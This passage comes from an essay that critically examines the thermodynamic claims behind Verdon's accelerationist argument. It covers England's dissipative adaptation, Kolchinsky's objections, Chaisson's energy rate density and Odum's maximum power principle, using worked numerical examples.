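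Martyushev and Seleznev also propose a bolder, generalised principle, which they expect to become basic to the study of biological, economic and social systems. If true, it would strongly support premise 1. They treat it as a hypothesis that nobody has refuted. They exclude chemical schemes like Bruers's because the entropy production of the separate reactions adds up, so the system is not "complex" in their sense. It is unclear how to tell in advance whether an economy or a biosphere would count as complex.

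Other defenders treat the principle as a procedure for making the best prediction from limited information, and give up the claim that it is a law of nature. A meteorologist who knows only the season would similarly forecast average weather. *Maximum Caliber Inference and the Stochastic Ising Model* (2016) describes MaxEnt, the method behind this approach, as "merely an algorithm, a messenger". On this view, a failed prediction is useful because it shows that the forecaster has left out some important physics and needs to look for it.

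The inference view explains why Paltridge could do well with so little information, and it may be the most defensible version of the principle. Martyushev and Seleznev reject it because it would make the principle impossible to refute. The inference view also doesn't help the argument from physics, because a rule for guessing well with limited information doesn't describe anything that pushes matter in one direction. It therefore gives Verdon no "thermodynamic bias" for civilisations to lean into.

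### Why the route matters

In 1975 the physicist Rolf Landauer gave a reason to doubt that any rule based on entropy production alone could predict the state of a driven system. He argued that the share of time a driven system spends in each of two states depends on the conditions between them, which is not true in equilibrium. For example, a ball shaken evenly in a landscape with two valleys spends more time in the deeper one, however high the ridge between them. But heating part of the ridge, so that the ball shakes harder there, can shift the balance between the valleys even though neither valley has changed.

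An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a particle hops between states A and B by two routes. On the first route, it hops from A to B at a rate of 4 per second and back at 1 per second. On the second route, these rates are swapped. The total rate is 5 per second in each direction, so the particle spends half its time in each state. If both rates on the first route increase tenfold, the totals become 41 from A to B and 14 from B to A, and the particle spends about three times as long in B as in A. If the rates on the second route increase tenfold instead, it spends about three times as long in A as in B.

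The heat released by each hop is the same in both arrangements, because it depends only on the ratio of 4 to 1. Their total entropy production is also the same, because they are mirror images. Yet they favour opposite states, so entropy production alone cannot determine which state is favoured. *Heat bounds and the blowtorch theorem* (2012) formulates Landauer's insight precisely, in mathematical terms, for systems that hop at random between separate states. Christian Maes notes in *Frenesy* (2019) that pairs of states joined by such conflicting routes are common in natural models.

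A library's books would produce a great deal of entropy if they burned, yet they can stay on the shelves for centuries because nothing ignites them. Verdon ranks futures by how much free energy they turn into entropy, but his ranking leaves out how matter would get to each of them.

Rupe and Crutchfield conclude that physics "still lacks basic principles of spontaneous self-organization" after more than a century of effort. The calculation for convection works very well near the first change of pattern. Further from equilibrium, the equations quickly become too hard to solve, and no general theory predicts which patterns will appear. The method that explains convection cells cannot explain hurricanes, for example. Researchers also lack an agreed definition of structure. Jupiter's Great Red Spot is visibly organised, but nobody knows how to express that organisation in a form that the equations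 of fluid motion could use.

The two researchers are promoting their own programme, which uses computers to learn descriptions of patterns from data, and they believe that principles of organisation can be found. A successionist may share that hope. The second law does not supply such principles, so newer proposals need their own evidence. These include England's dissipative adaptation and the maximum power principle, which holds that the systems that capture the most useful energy prevail.

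## Does driven matter evolve to dissipate more energy?

Jeremy England developed the theory that Verdon cites while he was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prigogine and Paltridge had looked for a quantity that a steady state minimises or maximises. England instead studied the sequence of arrangements that matter passes through and the heat it releases on the way. His theory can therefore take account of how matter reaches a state, as Landauer had argued any such theory must.

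England first calculated the minimum heat that self-replication must release. He and two colleagues then derived a formula for the relative odds of two outcomes. From this he developed dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis about large collections of particles. The mathematics starts from well-established physics, but Verdon's argument depends on the hypothesis, which goes beyond the mathematics.

### The minimum cost of a copy

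Suppose a molecule in water at temperature T changes from arrangement x to arrangement y and releases an amount of heat Q into the water. The probability P of this change, compared with that of its exact reverse, is given by

P(x → y) / P(y → x) = e<sup>Q/kT</sup>,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and kT is roughly the energy of a random molecular knock. Physicists call this relation local detailed balance. A change that releases 5 kT of heat is about 148 times as likely as its reverse. At 20 kT, about what a cell dissipates when it splits one molecule of its fuel, ATP, the odds are nearly 500 million to one. Crooks's theorem extends the relation to matter under an outside force, provided that the force also runs backwards in the reverse case. England assumed that the molecules move partly at random, but *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) recovered his version of the relation from deterministic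 laws of motion, so it does not depend on that assumption.

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this relation to things that copy themselves. Let state I be a flask that holds one bacterium and the food for another, and let state II be the same flask with two bacteria. Each description fits a vast number of microscopic arrangements, so England averaged over all the histories that lead from I to II:

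P(II → I) / P(I → II) = ⟨e<sup>−Δs</sup>⟩ ≥ e<sup>−⟨Δs⟩</sup>.

Here Δs is the entropy production along one history, in units of k, and the angle brackets mean an average. The inequality holds because an average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms gives a sharper version of the second law:

⟨Δs⟩ ≥ ln [P(I → II) / P(II → I)].

The harder a change is to undo, the more entropy it must produce. Now let g be the rate at which a replicator copies itself, and δ the rate at which a copy decays back into the raw materials it came from. In a very short time dt these events have probabilities g dt and δ dt. The dt cancels, which leaves England's bound on the average entropy produced per copy:

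Δs ≥ ln(g/δ).

A replicator that copies itself a thousand times as fast as it decays must produce at least ln 1,000 (about 6.9) units of entropy per copy.

England applied the bound to an RNA molecule that copies itself by forming a single chemical bond. The molecule doubles in about an hour, and the bond survives in water for about four years. He estimated that copying must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The reaction releases about 10, which is close to the minimum. The corresponding bond in DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories per mole. The reaction releases less than that, so a DNA molecule could not copy itself this fast in this way.

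RNA has the advantage in this comparison because it is fragile. England concluded that one strategy for success among replicators is "to be simpler in construction and more prone to spontaneous degradation". This is a problem for premise 1, because the bound that links growth to dissipation also favours things that are less organised and less durable.

The bound gives Verdon some support. If two replicators are equally durable and equally organised, the one that gives off more heat has the higher maximum growth rate, and England accordingly linked fitness to how well an organism exploits the energy around it. But the bound only limits how fast a replicator can grow, so a replicator can release extra heat without growing any faster. Matter can also produce plenty of entropy without replicating at all, as a burning candle does.

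England also applied the bound to the bacterium *E. coli*. Growing at full speed, it releases about 220 kT of heat for each of the roughly 1.6 billion peptide bonds (links in protein chains) in the new cell. To find the minimum, England needed the probability that a cell would turn back into food. Nobody has seen this happen, but he reasoned that it must be less likely than every peptide bond in the cell breaking spontaneously within one 20-minute division, when such a bond normally lasts about 600 years. This gave a minimum of 42 kT per bond, so the bacterium released less than six times the minimum. England added that the bound might allow *E. coli* to grow much faster while releasing the same heat. The speed of its chemical reactions probably limits its growth far more than thermodynamics does.

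### Kolchinsky's objection

*Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) accepts the framework but rejects this use of it. England defined decay as a replicator's return to its exact raw materials. Kolchinsky shows that a replicator cannot both multiply by copying and decay in that way at a fixed rate per individual.

His argument uses a molecule X that forms from a raw material M. M can turn into X unaided, or an existing X can help it do so, which is copying. Both reactions can also run backwards, and both release the same free energy because each turns one M into one X. Local detailed balance then requires both to have the same ratio of forward to backward events.

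If that ratio is 1,000 and copying makes 1,000 new molecules in some period, the reverse of copying destroys one. Unaided decay would have to destroy more than one, say ten, to be the main cause of loss. At the same ratio, the unaided reaction would then make 10,000 new molecules, ten times as many as copying does. Most of the X would be forming without being copied, so calling X a replicator would be misleading.

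The contradiction doesn't arise for real replicators because they decay into something other than their starting materials. A dead bacterium leaves debris and does not turn back into sugar and oxygen. But copying and decay are then separate processes, and no general law relates the heat released by copying to the speed of decay. England assumed that a true reversal of copying is always slower than ordinary decay, which let him use measured decay rates in the bound. Kolchinsky points out that this assumption can be false for RNA. When enough of the by-product pyrophosphate is present, reversal can take as little as a minute per unit of the chain, while ordinary breakdown in water takes about four years.

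The assumption may be true for bacteria, but the bound is then so low that it is almost uninformative. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* die per generation, which gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division, less than the cell dissipates when it splits a single molecule of ATP. The actual figure, from England's own data, is about 3.3 × 10<sup>11</sup>, more than 40 billion times the minimum. England had obtained a much higher minimum by counting a cell as decayed only if its proteins completely disintegrated. He put the probability of that at about e<sup>−67,000,000,000</sup> per division, and Kolchinsky warns against trusting common-sense intuitions about events so unlikely.

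The inequality between states I and II still holds after this criticism, but it doesn't support the popular reading that physics requires replicators to give off a minimum amount of heat to grow fast and last long. Piñero and Solé (2018), in *Nonequilibrium entropic bounds for Darwinian replicators*, extended England's approach to other kinds of replicator, including molecules that copy themselves only in cooperation with others. Even on England's terms, they found no kind that always has the highest minimum dissipation, because the ranking can change as the mixture becomes more crowded.

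An earlier result connects dissipation to evolution more securely. Kolchinsky (2021), in *A thermodynamic threshold for Darwinian evolution*, considered replicators in a vessel with a steady inflow of raw material and a steady outflow of everything. One type can drive another to extinction only if the relative difference in their fitness is at least e<sup>−σ</sup>, where σ is the free energy that the winner dissipates per copy, in units of kT. The self-copying RNA dissipates about 5 kT, so selection cannot eliminate a rival that is less than about 0.7 per cent worse. At equilibrium nothing dissipates and all types coexist, so natural selection cannot operate. Evolution therefore needs a flow of free energy, but this too is a minimum, and it doesn't imply that selection favours whichever type dissipates most.

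### The odds between two outcomes

A minimum cost cannot predict what matter will do. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, therefore compared two possible outcomes of the same process. Their equation is easiest to read in the later form given by Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation*. If matter starts in one state and may end in state 1 or state 2, the odds are

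P<sub>1</sub>/P<sub>2</sub> = e<sup>−(E<sub>1</sub>−E<sub>2</sub>)/kT</sup> × R<sub>1</sub>/R<sub>2</sub> × ⟨e<sup>−W/kT</sup>⟩<sub>2</sub> / ⟨e<sup>−W/kT</sup>⟩<sub>1</sub>.

The factor with the energies, E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub>, makes the lower-energy state more likely. This factor alone determines the odds if no outside force acts and enough time passes.

R is the probability that the matter would return to its starting state in the same time if all motions and the outside force ran backwards. It measures kinetic accessibility, or how easily the matter can get from one state to the other. An outcome becomes more likely when it is easier to reverse, because a low barrier between two states makes it easier to move in both directions.

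W is the work that the matter absorbs from the outside force and dissipates on the way. The subscripts in this factor are swapped, with state 2 on top, so state 1 is favored when its average of e<sup>−W/kT</sup> is small. That average is small only if W is large in nearly every history. A few histories with little dissipation can raise it greatly, because e<sup>−W/kT</sup> is 1 when W is zero and nearly 0 when W is 20 kT.

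The table shows an invented example. Every outcome in it has the same energy and the same accessibility, so only the dissipated work differs.

| Outcome | Work dissipated on the way | Average work | Average of e<sup>−W/kT</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 kT every time | 5 kT | 0.0067 |
| Erratic | 20 kT half the time, otherwise none | 10 kT | 0.5 |
| Nearly always high | 20 kT in 999 cases out of 1,000, otherwise none | 19.98 kT | 0.0010 |

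The steady outcome is about 74 times as likely as the erratic one (0.5/0.0067), although it dissipates only half as much on average. The last outcome is nearly seven times as likely as the steady one. So the outcome with higher average dissipation is less likely in the first comparison and more likely in the second. In their general theory, Perunov and colleagues subtract a term for fluctuations from the average dissipation, and say that maximising the average alone does not predict the likely result. This distinguishes their theory from maximum entropy production.

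Accessibility can easily outweigh dissipation. If the barrier to the steady outcome were 7 kT higher, that outcome's R would fall by a factor of about 1,100, and the erratic outcome would be about 15 times as likely.

The formula is exact but hard to use. To find R, a researcher needs to know the rates of all possible changes in the system. Perunov and colleagues admit that with such knowledge "we may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation". The work term is also difficult to measure, since its value may depend on events too rare to observe. In the last row of the table, the one case in a thousand contributes almost the whole average. Perunov and colleagues avoid part of this problem by averaging over only the likely histories, but they then need the reversal probabilities for those histories.

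### How matter might adapt without copying itself

Perunov and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a particle that hops between three pits in a row. The pits are equally deep, the barriers between them equally high, and the particle starts in the middle. An outside force then raises and lowers the left pit and its barrier together. The particle usually hops left when that barrier is low. The left pit is then low too, so the particle drops into it and releases heat. The climb back out is always the same height because the pit and barrier move together.

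If the barriers are normally 10 kT high, leftward hops are 148 times as frequent as rightward ones at the point in the cycle that most favors them, and about 27 times as frequent over a full cycle. A typical leftward hop releases about 5 kT of heat, and a rightward hop releases none. The force helps the particle over the barrier, and the energy it supplies then escapes as heat, so that energy cannot help the particle return.

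The researchers designed this example so that returning would be equally easy from both sides. In a second example, two routes connect the same pair of pits, and the barrier on one rises as the barrier on the other falls. The force can now push the particle out along one route and help it back along the other. Perunov and colleagues note that much of the heat in a driven system can come from "futile cycles that go around in circles". A fan heater in an empty room, for example, dissipates energy steadily without producing any new structure.

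Dissipative adaptation extends the first example to vast numbers of particles. A cluster of particles has natural vibration frequencies that depend on its shape. If an outside force matches one of them, the cluster absorbs much more energy, as a child's swing does when pushed at the right moment. The extra energy can carry the cluster over a barrier into a new shape, and once that energy has escaped as heat, the change is hard to undo. These changes should accumulate until the matter looks adapted to the force, even though nothing in it has copied itself or undergone natural selection.

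This step is a hypothesis that assumes many very different arrangements are about equally accessible, so that differences in dissipation can determine which one arises. Perunov and colleagues call their case for this hypothesis a "plausibility argument", and England has said that researchers need to test the assumption in each system.

The theory does give self-replication a special place. A structure that reliably dissipates work has to keep changing, or the energy will go into futile cycles. But if it changes shape, it may lose its ability to absorb energy. Copying solves this problem because it changes the system as a whole while preserving the pattern that absorbs the energy. Perunov and colleagues write that for self-replicators, the thermodynamic account of adaptation and Darwin's "become one and the same". This gives Verdon some basis for treating natural selection as a special case.

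England's hypothesis, however, concerns how a state came about, not whether it will go on dissipating energy at a high rate. England has acknowledged that the most likely result is sometimes a heap of broken glass rather than a goblet that resonates with the driving force. A goblet that shatters at its resonant frequency has absorbed a lot of energy, but its fragments may absorb very little. He has also noted that close to equilibrium his account agrees with Prigogine's rule that the system ends with entropy production at a minimum.

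### Simulations and experiments

Perunov and colleagues previewed a first test in 2014, and Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England published such a test in 2017. They simulated particles that reacted at random while a force pushed on them at a fixed frequency. The arrangement of the particles determined which frequencies made the mixture vibrate most. Over time, the mixture came to resonate at the frequency of the force. The resonant structures absorbed extra work, which helped to stabilise them.

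Ueltzhöffer counts this study as support for the theory, along with another that Jordan Horowitz and England published in the same year. Horowitz and England simulated mixtures of chemicals linked by a random network of reactions. An outside source could force the reactions strongly, but only at rare combinations of concentrations. A mixture changing at random would almost never reach one. Some mixtures settled close to equilibrium, but others reached these combinations far more often than chance would explain.

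These results support the hypothesis, because the adapted states were rare and the models included no selection by reproduction. But they come from simulations by the theory's author and his colleagues, who designed the settings to make adaptation possible. The simulations cannot show how common such settings are in nature.

England has also pointed to experiments that fit the theory. In one, silver nanoparticles clumped together in laser light, and the clumps' resonance shifted towards the laser's wavelength. In another, researchers placed 40 metal beads in oil under a strong voltage. The beads gathered into branching, tree-like shapes that conducted electricity better, so the system dissipated energy faster than when it started. The beads aren't alive, but they behave as Verdon would expect. However, England found these results in the existing literature and interpreted them afterwards,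 which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The bead experiment shows that dissipation sometimes rises as order forms, which convection cells had already shown.

In a third experiment, chemists shook a mixture of small molecules that stack into fibres. Some of the molecules were rings of six units and others were rings of seven. The seven-unit fibres normally grew faster, but shaking broke the six-unit fibres more easily. Since fibres grow from their ends, each break gave the six-unit fibres more places to grow, which let them compete with the seven-unit fibres. The ability to absorb work from the shaking did help a structure spread here, but it helped because the structure was fragile, much as in England's comparison of RNA with DNA.

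Later work by England and others moved away from dissipation as the main predictor. In 2021 Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues published an experiment with small robots, each with two flapping arms. The researchers enclosed a few robots in a ring, where they could move only by pushing against one another. When the arms flapped in a regular pattern, the robots' movements settled into an orderly, repeating sequence. The order disappeared when the researchers made the flapping random.

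Chvykov and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call rattling, which measures how strongly and randomly the outside force jostles a system in a given arrangement. An arrangement becomes exponentially less likely as its rattling increases, because the system soon leaves arrangements that shake it about and lingers in calmer ones. Heating part of the ridge has a similar effect in Landauer's example of the two valleys. The orderly robots still use energy, so the experiment does not show that matter tends to dissipate as little as possible. But the rule that predicted their behaviour does not make arrangements more likely because they dissipate more.

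Extra dissipation can even make processes in living cells work less well. Marco Baiesi and Christian Maes argued in 2018 that there is no general link between dissipation and how well biological processes work. They modeled molecular motors, daily biological clocks and the way senses adjust to a constant signal. In some conditions, each performed worse as it dissipated more power, because performance also depends on details such as how easily the parts can move from one state to another.

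Researchers still pursue the idea. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) applies it to quantum physics, using a standard model of a two-state system in contact with its surroundings. *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026) uses dissipation as a control that can steer tiny self-propelled particles towards a chosen structure. According to the paper, without such control the particles still tend to form random components that are "not adapted to the environment". This suggests that driven matter does not reliably adapt by itself.

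### What Verdon adds to England's results

The evidence supports the modest claim that a flow of energy can sometimes bring matter into arrangements that look tuned to whatever drives it, even without reproduction, because changes that reliably release energy are hard to undo. This tendency depends on strong conditions, and researchers have to check in each case whether other factors outweigh it. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits England with much more than this, as the table shows.

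| Verdon's claim | What England and his colleagues provide |
|---|---|
| Life emerged through dissipative adaptation | A possible mechanism, with no account of how life actually began |
| The universe exponentially favours futures that turn more free energy into entropy | Odds between two outcomes of one driven system, which also depend on energy, accessibility and reliability |
| Matter adapts so as to capture more free energy | A tendency towards states that absorbed energy while forming, and that may absorb less afterwards |
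| More consumers of free energy are "more optimal" | A disputed minimum cost per copy, which simple and fragile replicators can reduce |
| Evolution is a special case of the principle | Agreement between the two accounts where matter copies itself |
| Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation | Nothing |
| People should help the process to accelerate | Nothing |

The claim about the universe is the largest addition. England's formula applies to a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature while an outside force does work on it. A pond in sunlight roughly fits that description, but the universe as a whole doesn't, because nothing lies outside it to supply the heat or the force. The formula also doesn't rank futures by their total entropy. If it did, black holes would rank far above civilisations, since a black hole with the mass of the Sun has roughly 10<sup>19</sup>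 times the Sun's entropy.

Crooks's theorem cannot rank possible futures by likelihood either. It explains why a scrambled egg doesn't unscramble, but not whether an egg is more likely to be scrambled or boiled.

England's results don't address intelligence, but Ueltzhöffer has tried to connect them to it. He starts from a theorem that Susanne Still and colleagues published in 2012. Any physical system that responds to its surroundings carries some information about them. Some of it helps predict what they will do next, and the rest is useless. According to the theorem, the useless part can never exceed the work the system dissipates, measured in units of kT. A system that wastes very little energy must therefore carry mostly predictive information.

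The theorem links prediction to wasting less energy, while dissipative adaptation favours dissipation, so the two seem to conflict. Ueltzhöffer answers that structures feed on energy that other structures have already degraded. The Sun releases the nuclear energy in hydrogen, living things use the difference between sunlight and the cold night sky, and further structures can live off living things. Each level leaves less free energy for the next. At the highest levels a structure can barely get enough energy to maintain itself, so only efficient structures survive, and efficient structures have to predict. He holds that the second law still favours such a structure over no structure.

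This is a better argument for premise 2 than anything in Verdon's notes, and it resembles what Verdon told Hsu in 2026 about systems that must predict their environment to persist. But it is still a qualitative sketch. Ueltzhöffer assumes that new levels keep forming given enough time and enough variety of possible structures, and he proposes simulations to test whether predictive structures would appear. He also attributes prediction to a shortage of energy, and gives no reason to expect the most intelligent systems to use the most energy.

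## Do more complex systems use more energy, and do heavy energy users win?

In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the Harvard astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) argues that more complex things have more energy flowing through each kilogram of them. He calls this quantity energy rate density. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts and has a mass of about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> kilograms, so its energy rate density is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram (W/kg). A 65-kilogram adult who lies still all day uses about 81 watts, or 1.2 W/kg, which is about 6,000 times the Sun's figure.

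The table gives a selection of his values, converted to watts per kilogram.

| System | When it appeared | Energy rate density (W/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 billion years ago | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 5 billion years ago | 0.0002 |
| Algae and similar organisms | Over 470 million years ago | 0.1 |
| Fish and amphibians | 500 to 370 million years ago | 0.4 |
| Reptiles | 320 million years ago | 0.3 |
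| Mammals | 200 million years ago | 4 |
| Flowering plants | 125 million years ago | 0.7 |
| Birds in flight | 125 million years ago | 9 |
| Farming societies | 10,000 years ago | 10 |
| Industrial societies | 200 years ago | 30 |
| Human society, world average | Today | 50 |
| Cars | Recent decades | 100 |
| Jet aircraft | Today | 1,000 |

The human brain uses 15 W/kg, more than animal bodies but less than modern societies. When Chaisson plots such values against when each system first appeared, they rise slowly at first and then steeply. He reads this as a single curve of growing complexity across physical, biological and cultural evolution.

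His explanation is that every organised system needs a flow of energy to build and maintain it. A star with no energy flowing through it would collapse, and a person who stops eating dies. He divides the energy flow by mass because a star handles far more energy than a flower, although the flower is surely more complicated. He also proposes a kind of natural selection for stars and cities as well as organisms, in which systems that can manage a suitable flow of energy last and the rest fall apart.

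Chaisson's is the best numerical case for the complexity version of premise 1, and it is more careful than Verdon's. Chaisson finds no sign in his data that systems maximise either energy flow or entropy production. He thinks each kind of system has a suitable range of energy flow, and that too little starves it and too much destroys it. He denies that the trend has a goal, and he does not equate energy rate density with intelligence.

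### The toaster

A 1,000-watt toaster that weighs 1.5 kilograms has an energy rate density of about 670 W/kg while it is on. That is more than 500 times the figure for a resting human and about 45 times that for a human brain. It is also higher than the figure for a Boeing 747, which is about 610 W/kg if calculated from the power and weight Chaisson quotes, 110 megawatts and 180 tons. Chaisson gives the 747 a value of 2,700 W/kg, which doesn't match those numbers.

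The comparison could be called unfair because the toaster is running and the human is resting. Chaisson insists on comparing like with like, since the same animal can have very different values at different times. A horse uses about 0.8 W/kg at rest, 30 in regular exercise and 50 at full exertion, so comparing a flying insect with a sleeping mammal would be misleading. This rule works well for animals, which all have a resting rate, but a toaster at rest uses nothing and so would have no complexity at all. Averaging over the day doesn't help much either. A toaster that runs for five minutes each morning averages 2.3 W/kg, slightly above the 2 W/kg of a person going about an ordinary day, and by this measure its complexity would rise if it were used more often.

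Chaisson also warns against making too much of outliers, because he expects each category of system to cover a range of values. But toasters' high values are systematic, because any light device that turns electricity into heat will score highly. For example, a 2,000-watt hair dryer that weighs half a kilogram reaches 4,000 W/kg.

His boldest reply is to accept the ranking. He asks why machines, "including vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers", should be less complex than the people who built them. Machines do things that bodies cannot, and he thinks a jet aircraft may well be a hundred times as complex as a thinking mammal. He makes exceptions for pencils, mousetraps and can openers, which he regards as simple devices not sustained by a continuing flow of energy.

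This reply is consistent, but it undermines his case against rival measures. Chaisson rejects the number of genes as a measure of complexity because humans have about 22,300, a banana has 37,000 and an apple has 57,000. He rejects genome size partly because a lungfish has about 40 times as much DNA as a human. By the same standard, the fact that energy rate density ranks lawn mowers above people ought to count against it. If he is willing to revise common sense to accept that ranking, he needs some other reason to reject gene counts.

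The physician Ken Solis (2023), in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, traces the problem to the lack of an independent check. He compares the metric to a new blood test for heart attacks. If doctors diagnosed heart attacks only by the new test, it would appear to detect every one, and nobody would learn whether it worked. Similarly, a high energy rate density cannot show that a system is complex unless other evidence also indicates that it is. Solis adds that many published values count all the energy entering a system, including what it wastes, so a more efficient system can look simpler just because it wastes less. If better insulation let a toaster brown the same bread with half the power, its score would fall by half.

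### Mice, bacteria and dying stars

Small animals are also a problem for the measure. Among mammals, energy use per kilogram falls as body mass rises, roughly as mass to the power of −0.2. A 4,000-kilogram elephant is 200,000 times as heavy as a 20-gram mouse, so each kilogram of mouse uses about 11 times as much energy as each kilogram of elephant. Few biologists would conclude that the mouse is 11 times as complex. Small animals lose heat faster for their size and live at a faster pace.

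Bacteria are harder still to fit onto the curve. In 2008, Anastassia Makarieva and colleagues compared the resting metabolic rates of more than 3,000 species, from bacteria to elephants. The main groups all averaged between about 0.3 and 9 W/kg, although the organisms differed in mass by a factor of about 10<sup>20</sup>. A resting human falls well inside that range. Growing bacteria use far more. England's figures for *E. coli* imply that the cell releases about 1.4 billionths of a joule during a 20-minute division. If the cell weighs a trillionth of a gram, that is about 1,200 W/kg, more than a jet aircraft in the table above.

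Comparing a growing bacterium with a resting person is unfair by Chaisson's rule, but even a resting bacterium does not clearly use less energy per gram than the person. Bacteria are also among the oldest living things, so they would appear far above the curve more than three billion years ago, when the values were supposed to be low.

The choice of points therefore matters a great deal. *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (Chaisson, 2011) bases its main curve on six: the Milky Way, the Sun, the Earth's outer layers, plants, animals and human society. Chaisson restricts the study to systems that helped to produce life on Earth. This suits an account of how humans came about, but it is a poor test of whether the universe has a general tendency, because he chose the sequence by working back from its most energetic member.

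The restriction leaves out cases such as a star ten times as massive as the Sun, which, according to Chaisson, reaches 0.4 W/kg when it fuses oxygen near the end of its life. That is more than four times his average for plants, 0.09 W/kg, and equal to his figure for fish. He accepts overlaps between neighbouring categories, and argues that such a star is more complex than a young one because different elements fuse in separate layers. This may be true, but it does not make the star as complex as a fish.

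The figure for human society depends on what counts as part of society. Chaisson divides the world's energy use, about 19 trillion watts, by the mass of the people alone to get 50 W/kg. He leaves out buildings, roads and vehicles for the same reason that he leaves out a person's clothes and an ant colony's soil. But clothes and soil use no fuel, while engines and heated buildings use most of the energy in his total.

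In 2020 Emily Elhacham, Ron Milo and colleagues estimated that everything humans have built and not yet thrown away weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Including this mass would reduce the figure for human society from 50 W/kg to about 0.02 W/kg, which is roughly a fifth of the figure for plants and below algae on the curve.

*What can we learn from a master plot of energy rate* (Martin van Duin, 2024) includes the whole mass of each system and covers a much larger set of systems, from a single protein to the observable universe. Energy rate density falls in several cases where complexity seems to rise. It falls as a person grows up, and it has fallen for human society because the mass of built things has grown faster than energy use. It also usually falls when small systems join to form larger ones. The highest values belong to small, very active systems, which are not necessarily complex.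 Most systems above about 100,000 W/kg are short-lived, such as bombs and supernovae.

The trend is partly real, because some new abilities did need more energy. Warm-blooded animals evolved from cold-blooded ones and use roughly ten times as much energy per kilogram, which supports a steady body temperature and a more active life. Large brains also need a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses at least a fifth of its energy. But these examples concern particular abilities in particular lineages, and they give no reason to expect that more energy flow will bring more complexity.

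### The maximum power principle

Even if energy use is a poor measure of complexity, heavy energy users might still tend to outcompete others. In 1922 the mathematician and chemist Alfred Lotka argued that organisms compete above all for available energy, so natural selection should favour those better at capturing it and using it to survive and reproduce. He expected the total flow of energy through living things to increase as long as some usable energy and matter remained untapped. Lotka presented this as a tendency that selection adds to the laws of thermodynamics, which only limit what can happen.

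The ecologist Howard Odum developed the idea into the maximum power principle, which holds that the systems that prevail are those that maximise their intake of energy and its conversion to useful work. He applied it to ecosystems and economies as well as organisms, and proposed it as a fourth law of thermodynamics. The principle supports Verdon's view of life better than entropy production does, because it explains why organisms would spread into unused pockets of free energy. For example, a plant that can live where no other plant grows doesn't have to compete for the sunlight there.

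But maximum power differs from maximum dissipation. In 1955 Odum and Richard Pinkerton illustrated the difference with the mathematics of electric circuits. Suppose a battery of voltage V and internal resistance r drives a device of resistance R. The useful power that reaches the device is

P = V²R / (R + r)²,

and the efficiency, the share of the energy that reaches the device, is R/(R + r). For a battery of 10 volts with an internal resistance of 1 ohm, the results are as follows.

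| Resistance of the device | Useful power | Total power drawn | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ohms | 16 W | 20 W | 80% |
| 1 ohm | 25 W | 50 W | 50% |
| 0.25 ohms | 16 W | 80 W | 20% |
| 0 ohms (short circuit) | 0 W | 100 W | 0% |

Useful power is greatest at an efficiency of 50 per cent. A short circuit dissipates the most energy but does no useful work. Odum warned that a system loses energy that turns to heat too quickly, because it cannot use that energy to capture more. A civilisation that followed his principle would try to get more work done, and would treat Verdon's conversion of free energy to entropy as a loss.

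Odum also knew that meandering rivers were an awkward case. They release the energy of falling water more slowly than they would if they ran straight downhill, although nothing prevents many of them from cutting a straighter channel. He hoped that a principle combining power with efficiency would cover both rivers and organisms. That makes the principle more flexible but harder to test, because either fast or slow use of energy could count as a success.

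### Tests with living things

The ecologist John DeLong tested the principle in 2008 against laboratory experiments in which two species competed. He concluded that it predicted the outcomes, with the advantage going to the species with greater power. This supports the principle directly, because the principle is about who wins. But high energy use can be a result of winning, since a winning population usually grows and a larger population uses more energy. A useful test therefore measures how much energy each species can capture before the competition is decided.

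A much longer experiment lets researchers watch energy use evolve. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Every day, his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose, which the bacteria use up before the next transfer. Cells that grow faster get more of the glucose and leave more descendants.

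Dustin Marshall, Lenski and colleagues reported in 2022 on the bacteria's energy use after 60,000 generations, when the cells had roughly doubled in size. Each evolved cell used more energy than an ancestral cell, as one would expect from the maximum power principle, but it used less for its size, so the winners had a lower energy rate density than the ancestors they had replaced. The evolved populations also grew faster and reached a greater total mass. A supporter of Odum can fairly point to the faster growth, but a supporter of Chaisson's measure would have to say either that the bacteria became simpler or that the change is too small to matter.

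In the same experiment, the flasks had always contained a second source of energy, citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat it and became several times as dense. Lotka expected selection to favour this sort of change. Yet the other 11 populations still had not evolved the ability after 60,000 generations. Selection strongly favoured it once it appeared, but could not produce the necessary mutations.

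### When thrifty users win

Cells often cannot use food both quickly and thoroughly, which biologists call a trade-off between rate and yield. Yeast, for example, can ferment a molecule of glucose to make two molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, or burn it completely with oxygen to make many times more. Fermentation leaves most of the glucose's energy unused but can supply ATP faster.

A wasteful strain of microbe can outgrow a more efficient one when they share a food supply. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fast strain doubles every hour and makes one new cell from each unit of sugar, while an efficient strain doubles every two hours and makes three. One cell of each starts in a shared flask with 1,033 units of sugar. After ten hours the sugar is gone, and the flask holds 1,024 fast cells and 32 efficient ones. The efficient strain used only about 10 units, and the fast strain used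 the rest.

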